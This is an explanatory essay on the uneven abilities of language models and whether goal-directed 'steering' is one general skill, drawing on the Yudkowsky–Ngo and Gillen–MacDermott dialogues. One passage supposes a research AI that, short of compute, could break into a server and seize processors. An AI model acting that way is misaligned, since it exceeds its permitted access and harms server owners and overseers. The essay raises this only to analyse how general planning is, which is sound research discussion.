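# What the Uneven Abilities of Language Models Show About a General Skill at Steering Outcomes

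## What is a jagged profile, and what does steering mean?

A jagged profile is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks that differs sharply from the human pattern. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have one. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. That month, Google DeepMind published a test on which the leading models still sometimes miscount the coffee mugs in a picture.

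According to one argument about the dangers of AI, steering, or bringing about chosen outcomes, is a single skill that works in every domain, so a system that acquires it in one field can use it in others. Models that excel in one domain and blunder in another look like evidence against this. How strong that evidence is depends on what the failures are and on what steering means.

### The low points in late 2026

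Examples of AI failure go out of date quickly, but in the DeepMind test the newest models still occasionally failed on questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 such prompts, which include counting objects, naming the colours of letters in a neon sign and obeying a formatting instruction. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the researchers ran 18 models on them repeatedly. On a single attempt, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. When a family counted only if every repeat of every variant was correct, their average fell to 85.8 percent. The highest score on this stricter measure was 92.4 percent, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

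Kelly and colleagues also hand-picked the questions, keeping a seed question only if at least one of five slightly older models had gotten it wrong at least once. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail at simple questions in general. Failures of visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped far less with visual perception than with text.

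Some weaknesses are more consistent. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (Elorian, 2026) presents a test of visual judgements that people make without effort. One question is whether two more books would fit on a library shelf with visible gaps, and GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each wrongly answered no on all three attempts. Other weaknesses are shrinking. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 13.3 percent of the time in 2025 and 66.7 percent a year later, compared with 89.1 percent for people.

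### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

In 1988, long before today's language models, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could outdo people at some intellectually demanding tasks while struggling with seemingly basic ones, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding as high-level reasoning taking relatively little computation and low-level perception taking a great deal. Moravec argued that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years but on abstract reasoning for hardly any time, so people mistake their most polished abilities for easy ones.

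The word "jagged" comes from a field experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues. They gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some working without AI and some with OpenAI's GPT-4. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced results more than 40 percent higher in quality. On another task, which the researchers chose to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it.

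The "frontier" in the title is the boundary between what the model can and cannot do. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner explains it with a diagram adapted from Mollick's, in which a smooth dashed line joins tasks that people find about equally hard. The model's frontier repeatedly crosses that line, so two tasks that look alike to a consultant can fall on opposite sides of the frontier.

In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers at OpenAI, named this unevenness "jagged intelligence". Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, quotes his post, which contrasts models with the human brain, where knowledge and problem-solving abilities "are all highly correlated" and grow together from birth to adulthood. A person who can do research mathematics can almost certainly also count mugs and plan a shopping trip, so people who see the first ability assume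 the others, which is unsafe with a language model.

Morris and colleagues turn the comparison with people into a number. For each task they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation. The result, a z-score, is the model's distance above or below people in units of ordinary human variation. They cap it at a limit such as plus or minus 3, so that one vastly superhuman result does not swamp the others. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the z-scores over all N tasks:

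J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

The worked example uses only two tasks and is purely illustrative. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, a z-score of 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41 percent, against a human average of 64.2 percent and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, a z-score of −1.02. The mean of the two z-scores is 0.49, and J is 1.50.

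J is zero whenever a model is above or below people by the same amount on every task, so a very weak system and a superhuman one can both have zero jaggedness. People's abilities are uneven too, but J uses their average profile as the baseline, so their own strengths and weaknesses count as flat. Jaggedness therefore measures how much the shape of a model's profile differs from the human one, but not what causes the difference.

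### Prediction and steering

Much of the current vocabulary for the claim about a general steering skill comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would be lethal. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, their online supplement to the book, defines intelligence as whatever does the work of prediction and steering, much as one might define an engine as whatever turns some other form of energy into motion. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles all do this, though they have little in common inside.

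Prediction means anticipating what will happen, and there is roughly one good way to grade it. Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance of occurring. If a forecaster's score is the probability it gave to the actual outcome, claiming certainty scores 0.8 on average, while the honest answer of 80 percent scores only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so this rule rewards overconfidence. If the score is instead the logarithm of that probability, a forecaster who gives the event probability p scores 0.8 log p + 0.2 log(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p is exactly 0.8. The total logarithmic score is also the same whether the forecaster treats sky colour and wet ground as one question or two. Because all predictions are checked against the same reality, good predictors with the same information tend towards the same answers.

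Steering means choosing actions so that the world ends up in a particular state. Yudkowsky and Soares include planning, decision-making, design and avoiding obstacles. Systems that are skilled at steering need not converge, because they can aim for different outcomes. Two opposing generals, for example, may be equally able and want opposite things. The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem gives this formal backing. Roughly, it implies that anything pursuing some outcomes over others is either inefficient or behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function, which is a rule for trading outcomes off against each other. Evidence can correct the probabilities but not the utility function.

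Prediction and steering are intertwined in a working system. For example, a physicist who wants better predictions has to steer by designing an experiment, building the apparatus and changing the plan when the magnets turn out to be too weak.

Their example of steering in a narrow domain is Stockfish, a chess program. Whatever a human opponent tries, Stockfish picks moves that lead to a board where the opponent is in checkmate, and it does this better than any person can. It can do nothing outside chess. Under their definition, then, a system can steer well in one domain and not at all in others.

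Whether the same skill is used across domains is a separate question, which the supplement touches on only in a footnote. Yudkowsky and Soares observe there that an instructor can teach someone to drive without knowing where the pupil will want to go. This supports a skill that serves many goals within one domain, since the pupil still makes every trip by car. A skill that serves many domains needs further argument, and the engine comparison doesn't provide it, because machines that do the same work may have nothing in common internally.

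### How a language model is made

A language model starts out as a predictor. In the first stage, pretraining, developers show it a huge amount of text and adjust it to put more probability on the word that actually comes next, using the logarithmic score described above. In the second stage, they use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check accepts or rejects each result, and training strengthens whatever led to acceptance. The training itself is uneven because this method suits some tasks better than others. It suits mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, and programming, where code passes or fails its tests. Toner's counterexamples include business strategy, where results take years to arrive, and planning children's summer camps, which isn't intellectually demanding but has no obvious reward signal.

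Pretraining can already yield something that looks like steering. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, shows this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia devised a language of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. Each "sentence" gives the starting board in 16 symbols, then the tile that moves at each step, then a full stop once the puzzle is solved. A small model learns to continue such sentences. It still guesses the next symbol, but that symbol is now a move, so a model that guesses well enough will put the tiles in order. We can't tell from the guesses whether the model works out where the moves lead or has picked up habits that happen to end in the right place.

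An agent is a language model in a loop with tools. The model writes out an action, such as a command to run or a button to click, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text. Engineers call that software a harness, and it can greatly affect how well the agent steers. In a case from July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions, although it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the changes to the software that raised the scores. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available from move to move, and the other condensed long histories to fit within the model's input limit. In September, the next model's best score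 was 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The earlier scores therefore measured memory as well as steering skill.

### The question

Under these definitions, a model that miscounts mugs fails at perception rather than steering, because the only outcome it has to bring about is a correct answer. A fairer test of the claim needs a case where a model pursues a goal in the world and fails to achieve it.

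One such case is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three frontier models each thought up and ran five real businesses to make as much profit as possible. All 15 businesses lost money, between $18 and $503 each, and together they made 12 sales. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, and each business had $1,000, a bank account, a browser, email and no human help during the 77-hour trial. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It made no sales but spent little on advertising.

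This result is easy to overstate because the companies ran for only three days, the rules forbade unsolicited sales messages, and the published results include no human entrepreneurs working under the same limits, who might well have lost money too. Still, the models came nowhere near their goal, even though it was clear and they had good tools. They belong to the same generation as the model that worked through a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which also required choosing a long series of steps towards a fixed end.

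So the question is this: if steering is one skill, why is a system that steers well in one place helpless in another?

On the uniform-skill view, a system with general steering skill should perform at a similar level everywhere, so a jagged profile shows that the skill is missing. On the shared-skill view, one reusable steering skill serves many domains, but each domain also requires its own knowledge, perception, memory and tools. A model that lacks any of these will fail however well it steers. On the separate-skills view, competent steering consists of many habits learned domain by domain, with no common core. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, comes close to this last view in Metz's article, saying that AI has "a lot of different skills" and no general intelligence.

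## Why would one steering skill lie behind many abilities?

The shared-skill view needs a reason why a system that learns to solve many different problems would end up with one steering skill instead of a separate skill for each. Yudkowsky gave one in September 2021, in two online conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which Soares moderated. The best-known language model at the time was GPT-3, which predicted text and had not been trained as an agent. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people could build an AI that is brilliant at science or mathematics but poor at pursuing goals in the world, and so get help from it safely. Ngo thought this was plausible, but Yudkowsky thought the abilities had too much in common for people to separate them easily.

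Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any single idea from the exchange as his main argument, because he was answering whatever Ngo raised. But together his replies make a case that starts with the form many problems share and ends with what training is likely to find.

### Searching for actions that score well

Very different problems can have the same form. An action a leads to a result R(a), a rule S scores that result, and the task is to find an a that makes S(R(a)) high. In chess, a is a series of moves and S is high for checkmate. In mathematics, a is a series of proof steps and S is high if they end at the theorem. For a cat, a is a pattern of signals to its muscles and S is high if it catches the mouse. Yudkowsky calls this work consequentialism. A planner does it by consequentialist reasoning, which means working out which actions lead to a wanted outcome, but Yudkowsky's term also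 covers anything else that does the same work.

One sign of a skill at steering outcomes is reaching the same outcome in different circumstances. If a person finds food in two very different environments, something in them must be selecting behaviour for its results. This doesn't take an explicit plan. A cat, as far as Yudkowsky knows, doesn't imagine possible hunts. Each failed pounce changes small parts of its brain, so that later those parts all push towards catching the mouse. People learn this way too, but they also search through plans in their heads, which Yudkowsky considers part of the reason why people have spaceships and cats don't.

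Reality is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. A long enough list of rules could in principle produce that behaviour without search. Yudkowsky compared a book of regulations with a hunter-gatherer who looks at a new situation, models it and searches for an action. To match the hunter-gatherer, the book would need a vast number of instructions of the form "if you observe this, do that".

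On the separate-skills view, a model's abilities come from a large collection of habits, much like a rulebook. Covering more varied problems takes more habits, while a search procedure can stay the same size. But a modern language model can store far more habits than a person could memorise, so it may handle a wide range of problems before the size of the collection becomes a handicap.

### Red cars and blue cars

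Developers train a model by gradient descent, which means changing its internal numbers a little at a time in whatever direction improves its score. This procedure has no built-in bias toward general skills over narrow ones. But Yudkowsky argued that a hard problem contains many subproblems, and that training will probably find patterns that work on all of them before it finds a separate solution for each. Mathematicians, for instance, prove lesser theorems on the way to a big one. A habit of breaking a goal into parts helps with every one of those theorems, so training reinforces it far more often than a habit that helps with only one.

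Yudkowsky's evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured skills like chipping flint handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the resulting brains could also design cars and nuclear power stations, although neither skill had ever been selected for. People have a visual cortex but, as Yudkowsky put it, no "Car Design Cortex". In 2008 he argued along these lines against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training in many specific domains. GPT-3 later generalised more widely, with a simpler design, than even Yudkowsky had argued.

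Yudkowsky concluded that if a developer trained a system only on driving red cars, the first good driver to come out of ordinary training would probably be able to drive blue cars too. Paint doesn't affect the brakes or the steering wheel, so whatever patterns training finds for red cars will be very close to the ones needed for blue cars. The system may never drive a blue car or need to, but it is at most a few changes away from being able to. He thought that someone who understood the design well enough could build a driver that was helpless in a blue car, but that this would take deliberate work.

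Yudkowsky made the same argument when Ngo imagined a planner that only solved hypothetical problems. If someone describes the actual world to it as a hypothetical, he replied, it will produce plans for the actual world, and a line of code could carry them out. On this account, an adviser and an agent can have the same skill and differ in how people have connected them to the world.

People can share methods without sharing goals, as the driving instructor in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* illustrates. Yudkowsky and Soares also count choosing which thoughts to think, and in what order, as steering. If that is right, writing a proof and writing a business plan both use steering, even before anyone acts on them.

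The car example gives this argument little support, however. Red and blue cars differ only in paint, which doesn't affect driving, so the comparison assumes that the abilities are closely related, which is the point in dispute. Mathematics and business might be that similar, or they might differ as much as a car and a helicopter. Yudkowsky said that he had never found a good way to explain what the various abilities have in common, and that people might need "homework exercises" to see it. The argument therefore depends heavily on evolution, which produced only one species that builds power stations, under conditions quite unlike those in which a language model is trained.

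### The all-or-nothing claim

Some people who share Yudkowsky's outlook go further and hold that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with no middle ground. They compare it to Turing-completeness. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory, while a system that falls just short can't, no matter how fast it runs. The equivalent they propose for minds is an algorithm that can make plans using any concept the system has just formed, however unfamiliar.

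On this view, nobody can build a general intelligence for mathematics alone. The fields of mathematics deal with such different objects that inventing a new field would take full general intelligence, which would work on any other subject too. Language models, on the same view, have an enormous stock of ready-made methods and fit the details of each prompt into the right one. They could therefore look clever almost everywhere while being unable to invent a new method.

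The comparison shows that some abilities have a sharp threshold, but it gives no particular reason to think planning is one of them. Ordinary computers have been Turing-complete for decades, and adding planning programs to them didn't produce general intelligence. The claim is also very hard to test. Its supporters accept that the crucial algorithm might first appear in a weak form, while older habits still produce most of the system's behavior. We would therefore expect uneven abilities both from a system that lacks the algorithm and from one that has only just acquired it.

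The shared-skill view doesn't depend on a threshold. A skill can serve many domains and still come in degrees, as planning does among people.

### Ngo's doubts

Yudkowsky had warned Ngo that anyone who doesn't know what it takes to prove a theorem will imagine mental abilities as more separate than they are. Ngo answered that ignorance can also mislead in the opposite direction, because as long as nobody knows the mechanisms behind human abilities, people will tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be much quicker to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so people's ignorance isn't evidence for either side.

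Ngo also gave a positive argument, based on training. Human ancestors had to survive all day in a harsh environment, so they evolved memory, motivation and the pursuit of goals alongside reasoning. They also passed on very little knowledge in their genes, so every child had to learn about the world afresh, which favoured a general ability to cope with new tasks. Yudkowsky accepted both points. But developers don't train language models under either condition. GPT-3 absorbed much of what people already knew, and its training favoured only traits that helped it predict text. Models could therefore have some of the abilities that always occur together in people without having the others. If so, human evolution is weaker evidence for a shared skill than it seems.

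Ngo said that running a company takes coherence over long periods, long-term memory, motivation and the ability to monitor one's own thinking, while mathematics seemed to him to depend much more on pattern recognition. The 15 loss-making businesses in the Andon Labs trial fit this contrast fairly well, though a three-day test is limited evidence. Yudkowsky objected that human mathematics is full of goals.

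Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether agency, the capacity to pursue goals in the world, comes in degrees. Ngo thought a system could have a little or a lot of the ability to reason about how its actions affect the world, and that the amount might depend on the training data. He suggested that an agent trained on experiments lasting hours or days might forget what it was doing over weeks. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the underlying facilities. He argued that someone in the 16th century who asked for one mRNA vaccine would be asking for nearly as much as someone who asked for a million. Ngo accepted the point about facilities but still thought a system could have a shallow version of this ability, just as GPT-3 had a shallow grasp of language.

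Yudkowsky suggested, and Ngo roughly agreed, that a system with a shallow version of this skill would have memorised a great many patterns for getting results. It would fail on an example slightly outside its training data, whereas a deep pattern would carry over. Yudkowsky began to illustrate this with a model that could multiply 27 by 18 but couldn't find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18, then conceded that Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, had shown these two abilities to be very close together. The concession helps his wider case, because the two tasks look different but turn out to share a pattern.

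Ngo also challenged this with the example of poetry. Someone who writes a poem line by line may plan only a few words ahead, yet the whole poem can be highly polished. If long-range results don't need long-range planning, then success at a difficult task is weaker evidence of what is going on inside the system. Yudkowsky answered that planning is only one way for a search to succeed, and that the strength of the search is what matters for safety. That may well be true, but it helps less with the question of whether there is one skill or many, because a strong search in poetry could consist of habits that are useless in anything else.

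Ngo's broadest complaint was that Yudkowsky relied too heavily on one very abstract idea, consequentialism. He saw a precedent in Yudkowsky's earlier emphasis on AI that improves itself. Yudkowsky acknowledged that AI had since become far more capable without self-improvement, and that he might have missed something there. He didn't change his mind about consequentialism, and replied that someone who had failed to grasp an abstraction could feel the same way Ngo did. Outsiders have no way to check that reply, but they can observe whether systems that are good at one hard thing become good at others.

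### From memorised plans to planning on the spot

Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott come closer to explaining the mechanism in a later dialogue, which they published unfinished. They consider an AI that can carry out a six-month machine learning research project and ask what else it would have to be able to do.

Gillen describes a spectrum of programs. A program at one end repeats an exact sequence of actions it has memorised. A program at the other end chooses every action on the spot, by reasoning backwards from a target outcome to the action most likely to bring it about. Programs in between have memorised increasingly abstract patterns, so they can handle new situations that resemble their training in some abstract way. The small model that learned to solve the 15 puzzle could be almost anywhere on this spectrum.

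MacDermott accepts the spectrum but doesn't think a system must have a single place on it. An AI might choose its chess moves by looking ahead and choose its jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without regard to their effect. He also argues that breadth of knowledge and breadth of consequentialist reasoning are probably two separate axes. Suppose the research AI runs short of computing power. It might fully understand how someone could break into a server and take over its processors, yet never consider doing so, because its planning doesn't extend to that part of its knowledge. A system like this could plan expertly within research and hardly at all elsewhere, so its abilities would be uneven even if its knowledge had no gaps.

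Gillen thinks this is true of weaker systems and becomes less true as abilities broaden. He argues that research constantly involves noticing that one lacks some knowledge, taking steps to get it, and then using it to continue planning. A model that is good at research must have practised this pattern in thousands of variants and contexts. Each time it follows the pattern, it also enlarges the area over which it can plan, which links MacDermott's two axes. Gillen grants that a model might learn the pattern too narrowly and fail in some odd set of situations. But a model with a very narrow version wouldn't be much use for new research, which keeps producing obstacles that nobody has met before.

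To back this up, Gillen says that in any truly novel six-month project he could find more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than seizing processors does. MacDermott has no refutation and says he might need to think about it for a while. This is the strongest point in the dialogue for a shared skill, but it depends on what "different" means. Gillen admits that the word isn't well defined here, and that it would have to reflect which things count as similar under a given training method. That may not match a person's judgment of which tasks are alike.

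MacDermott's alternative is that models get more capable by storing more useful work in advance. Two chess programs could search through possible moves in the same way, but one might judge positions by a few crude rules and the other by excellent learned estimates. The second will play far better, although it does no more planning. Similarly, a language model might improve at long tasks because its memorised habits combine more effectively, without any improvement in general planning.

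Gillen responds with the idea of robust planning, planning that still works when completely new obstacles appear. Stored solutions are least useful then, and he would call any algorithm that copes with such obstacles consequentialist, even a messy one built from habits. He thought the language models of the time mostly lacked this ability. For example, when given an easy variant of a well-known riddle, they tended to give the answer to the original.

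If Gillen's definition is right, part of the dispute about what is inside a model matters less. A thousand habits that together overcome new obstacles in every domain would be, for practical purposes, a general steering skill. A set of habits would support the separate-skills view only if it worked in some domains and failed in others.

MacDermott gives a reason to expect a habit of fetching relevant knowledge to work unevenly. Some language models have the "reversal curse", which means they can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Such a model will plan around a fact more easily from one direction than from the other. Gillen replies that only the stored knowledge is uneven, not the procedure for searching it. People who can recite the alphabet forwards may struggle to say it backwards, but they can work it out. Strategies such as thinking of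 a hundred related things, or considering where the answer might be found, are useful in any subject. If he is right, a capable research model in an unfamiliar field should try to find what it is missing, even if it fails.

MacDermott also proposed a thought experiment in which developers train a capable agent to output only the word "blah" whenever that word appears in the prompt. He was more than 80 percent confident that the agent would usually learn a simple exception rather than apply its planning to the goal of saying "blah". Gillen came to agree about a single word, but he still expected the model's many general problem-solving patterns to override a special case for longer stretches of behaviour. Both therefore accept that training can create small exceptions to a general skill, but they disagree about how large those exceptions can be.

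### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

In their 2021 exchange, Ngo and Yudkowsky came close to a forecast only about mathematics. Ngo's intuition was that an AI trained to prove theorems could go far beyond human level without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He said a shallow mind might be able to prove the ABC conjecture, a conjecture about whole numbers, by practising against itself and memorising huge numbers of fairly shallow proof patterns. Its broad memory and deep search would make up for understanding mathematics less deeply than people do. He wasn't sure this would work. He also thought a mathematician built like GPT-3 would need an outer program to direct the search, something like AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that plays board games by searching through possible moves.

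He was more doubtful about GPT-3's method. He suspected that "Stack More Layers", meaning scaling up the same kind of network and training, wouldn't by itself produce a true AGI, an AI with general intelligence comparable to a person's. He said GPT-3 was an interaction between vast numbers of memorised shallow patterns. MuZero, another DeepMind system, could be made to search further by its developers, but GPT-3 had no setting for search depth.

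Five years later, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and Claude had found. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper in English. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument, and the proof probably contained more of it than people had ever written.

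The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly this statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) lists 175,187 modules that compile without an error and finds that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

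Alpöge has said that he pointed out the direction and Claude came up with the crucial chain of "theta lifts", according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 in *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). The same report says the written-out proof is more than 250,000 pages long, and the mathematician Terence Tao says it will take time to digest.

Unlike the specialised prover in Yudkowsky's example, Claude is a general-purpose language model that people also use to write software and answer letters. That a system with so many other uses can prove a great theorem mildly supports the shared-skill view. The support would be stronger if anyone had shown that the proofs and the other tasks rely on the same mechanisms, since one network can hold many separate skills.

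The proof doesn't refute Yudkowsky's doubt about scaling, because developers didn't just scale up GPT-3. They added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives them something like the adjustable search that GPT-3 lacked. Gillen had already suggested, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in mind, that such reasoning may amount to a different algorithm that runs on top of the language model and generalises in its own way. Yudkowsky's doubt was about the old method alone, and nobody has scaled that method to its limit. But he also expected that the first systems to reach the highest levels would look different from the GPT line. Today's strongest models are recognisably its descendants, which is closer to the possibility he had in mind when he added that he could be wrong.

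It is harder to tell whether Claude's mathematics is deep or shallow in the sense of the 2021 exchange. The length of the proof is a poor guide, because a formal proof has to spell out every step and can be long for reasons unrelated to the underlying idea. A result from August 2026 is more informative. Anthropic had asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It didn't succeed, but as a byproduct it made a major advance on a related problem. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide it.

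Memorised proof patterns as shallow as the ones Yudkowsky had in mind seem unlikely to be enough for that. But Anthropic also describes the result as extending the reach of ideas that mathematicians already had, though a new combination of known ideas can still be a real idea. The evidence points towards deep patterns within mathematics, but how far they extend beyond it is a separate question.

The two episodes also differ in who chose the direction. In November a mathematician chose the general approach, so a human did part of the steering, and Claude's share is hard to measure. In August the staff had asked for something else, and Claude found the useful result while working on that request. It then offered to write up the findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them. This took only modest initiative, but more than Yudkowsky's shallow prover would need.

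Models' abilities are uneven even within mathematics. Also in August, Alpöge announced an answer to a long-standing question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, in a nearly 100-page paper written with Claude. Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer and topologist at Stanford, called the paper "so poorly written" in an interview with Quanta Magazine. Writing a clear paper is also a steering problem, where the goal is for readers to understand the proof. An automatic checker can reward a model for valid steps but not for clarity, so Ngo would predict this pattern if training sets the degree of each ability. One bad paper is weak evidence, though, and Alpöge was responsible for it too. Yudkowsky had already treated explanation as a separate matter in 2021, when he said how valuable it would be if an AI could save the world just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people.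 The Riemann proof came in nearly that form, as code that machines can check but people can't yet follow.

These results are hardest to reconcile with the all-or-nothing claim. Its supporters say that real originality in mathematics requires the full algorithm for general intelligence. If they are right, Claude probably has that algorithm, and its failures elsewhere must have another cause, such as poor vision or a weak early form of the algorithm. If Claude doesn't have it, original mathematics is possible without it and the claim is wrong. Either way, supporters can't cite miscounted mugs as proof that Claude lacks the general skill.

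The proof does less to settle the disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky. It shows that a general-purpose language model can do much of a very long search for a fixed goal, at least when a computer can check the answer and a mathematician has suggested where to look. That would have surprised people who thought such models could only imitate, but Ngo and Yudkowsky had both already named theorem-proving as an ability that might get far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky said that a system trained on proofs would plausibly be slower than others to generalise to action in the world, and would do so only at higher levels of ability. Testing his position against Ngo's would require training a model on proofs and seeing whether it gets better at something that contains no proofs.

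## When does an uneven profile count against a shared skill?

Many people who doubt that language models have a general skill argue from the uneven profile alone. Their argument is roughly that a general skill should work wherever it applies, but models solve some problems and fail at others that seem to need no more skill. They conclude that models don't have a general skill and that the models' successes come from something narrower.

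### Failures on neighbouring problems

Some of the best evidence against a shared skill comes from *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a Yale Review essay by Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute. Mitchell observes that people who are good at one thing are often good at similar things, whereas a model's success on one problem is a poor guide to how it will do on the next. She writes about intelligence rather than steering, but the same reasoning applies to both.

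One of Mitchell's examples is a school arithmetic problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are small. How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 190, because size doesn't affect the count. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when irrelevant details like this were added to problems. Mitchell also describes how OpenAI's GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, probably because it had already seen the earlier problems.

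These cases are harder to explain away than miscounted mugs, which may only reflect poor vision. Both versions of the kiwi problem are a few sentences of English about adding and doubling, so a model that can solve one has the knowledge, memory and reading ability to solve the other. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, told an interviewer that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and Mitchell quotes this as a sign that this weakness is fundamental.

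But the results she relies on are from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 rarely fail Google DeepMind's simple questions on a single attempt. The kiwi problem also isn't a direct test of steering, because it has no goal beyond the right answer. It does show that a skill can be narrower than it looks, as someone who holds the separate-skills view would expect.

### Strange intelligence

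The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) object to the idea of a general capacity itself in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is close to what this report calls steering. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and nobody has a principled way to list them all or decide how much each should count. Any single score for general intelligence therefore depends on arbitrary choices, and other equally reasonable choices would give a very different score. They conclude that general intelligence isn't a unified capacity, and that calling a system more general means only that it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments.

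Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. But they don't think a bizarre error shows a lack of general intelligence. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier mislabels it completely. Critics have taken this as proof that the classifier never understood its categories, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare it to an optical illusion, which fools people without anyone concluding that people are unintelligent. They also think that an excellent result on one kind of task doesn't show broad ability. If they are right, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence that Claude could run a shop.

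This is a strong argument against ranking minds on a single scale, but a weaker one against a shared skill. A car has one engine, but it takes three numbers to describe its speeds on tarmac, sand and ice, and there is no obviously right way to combine them. Similarly, a model's results could vary along thousands of dimensions even if one component contributed to all of them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that any such component exists, and cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that people have a set of more specific abilities. That is a claim about what causes the results, and a profile of results can't establish it by itself.

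### A toy model of a bottleneck

A made-up example shows why. Suppose that a model's success rate in a domain is its steering skill multiplied by the quality of its inputs there:

success = steering skill × domain inputs

Both quantities run from 0 to 1. The inputs include knowledge, perception, memory and tools. A bottleneck is an input so poor that the model fails even though it can steer. The table gives two imaginary models. One has a single steering skill but sees screens badly. The other sees screens well but has a separate steering skill for each domain, and its skill for screens is weak.

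| Imaginary model | Domain | Steering skill | Inputs | Success | Success with inputs raised to 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared skill | Writing code | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Shared skill | Operating a screen | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Separate skills | Writing code | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Separate skills | Operating a screen | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The two models have almost identical success rates. Testing them in more domains doesn't help, because each new domain adds one known number, the score, and at least one unknown number, the quality of the inputs. To tell the models apart, a researcher has to intervene, for example by replacing the picture of the screen with an accurate written list of its buttons and text boxes. The success rate would then rise from 0.27 to 0.88 for the model with a shared skill and stay at 0.27 for the model with separate skills.

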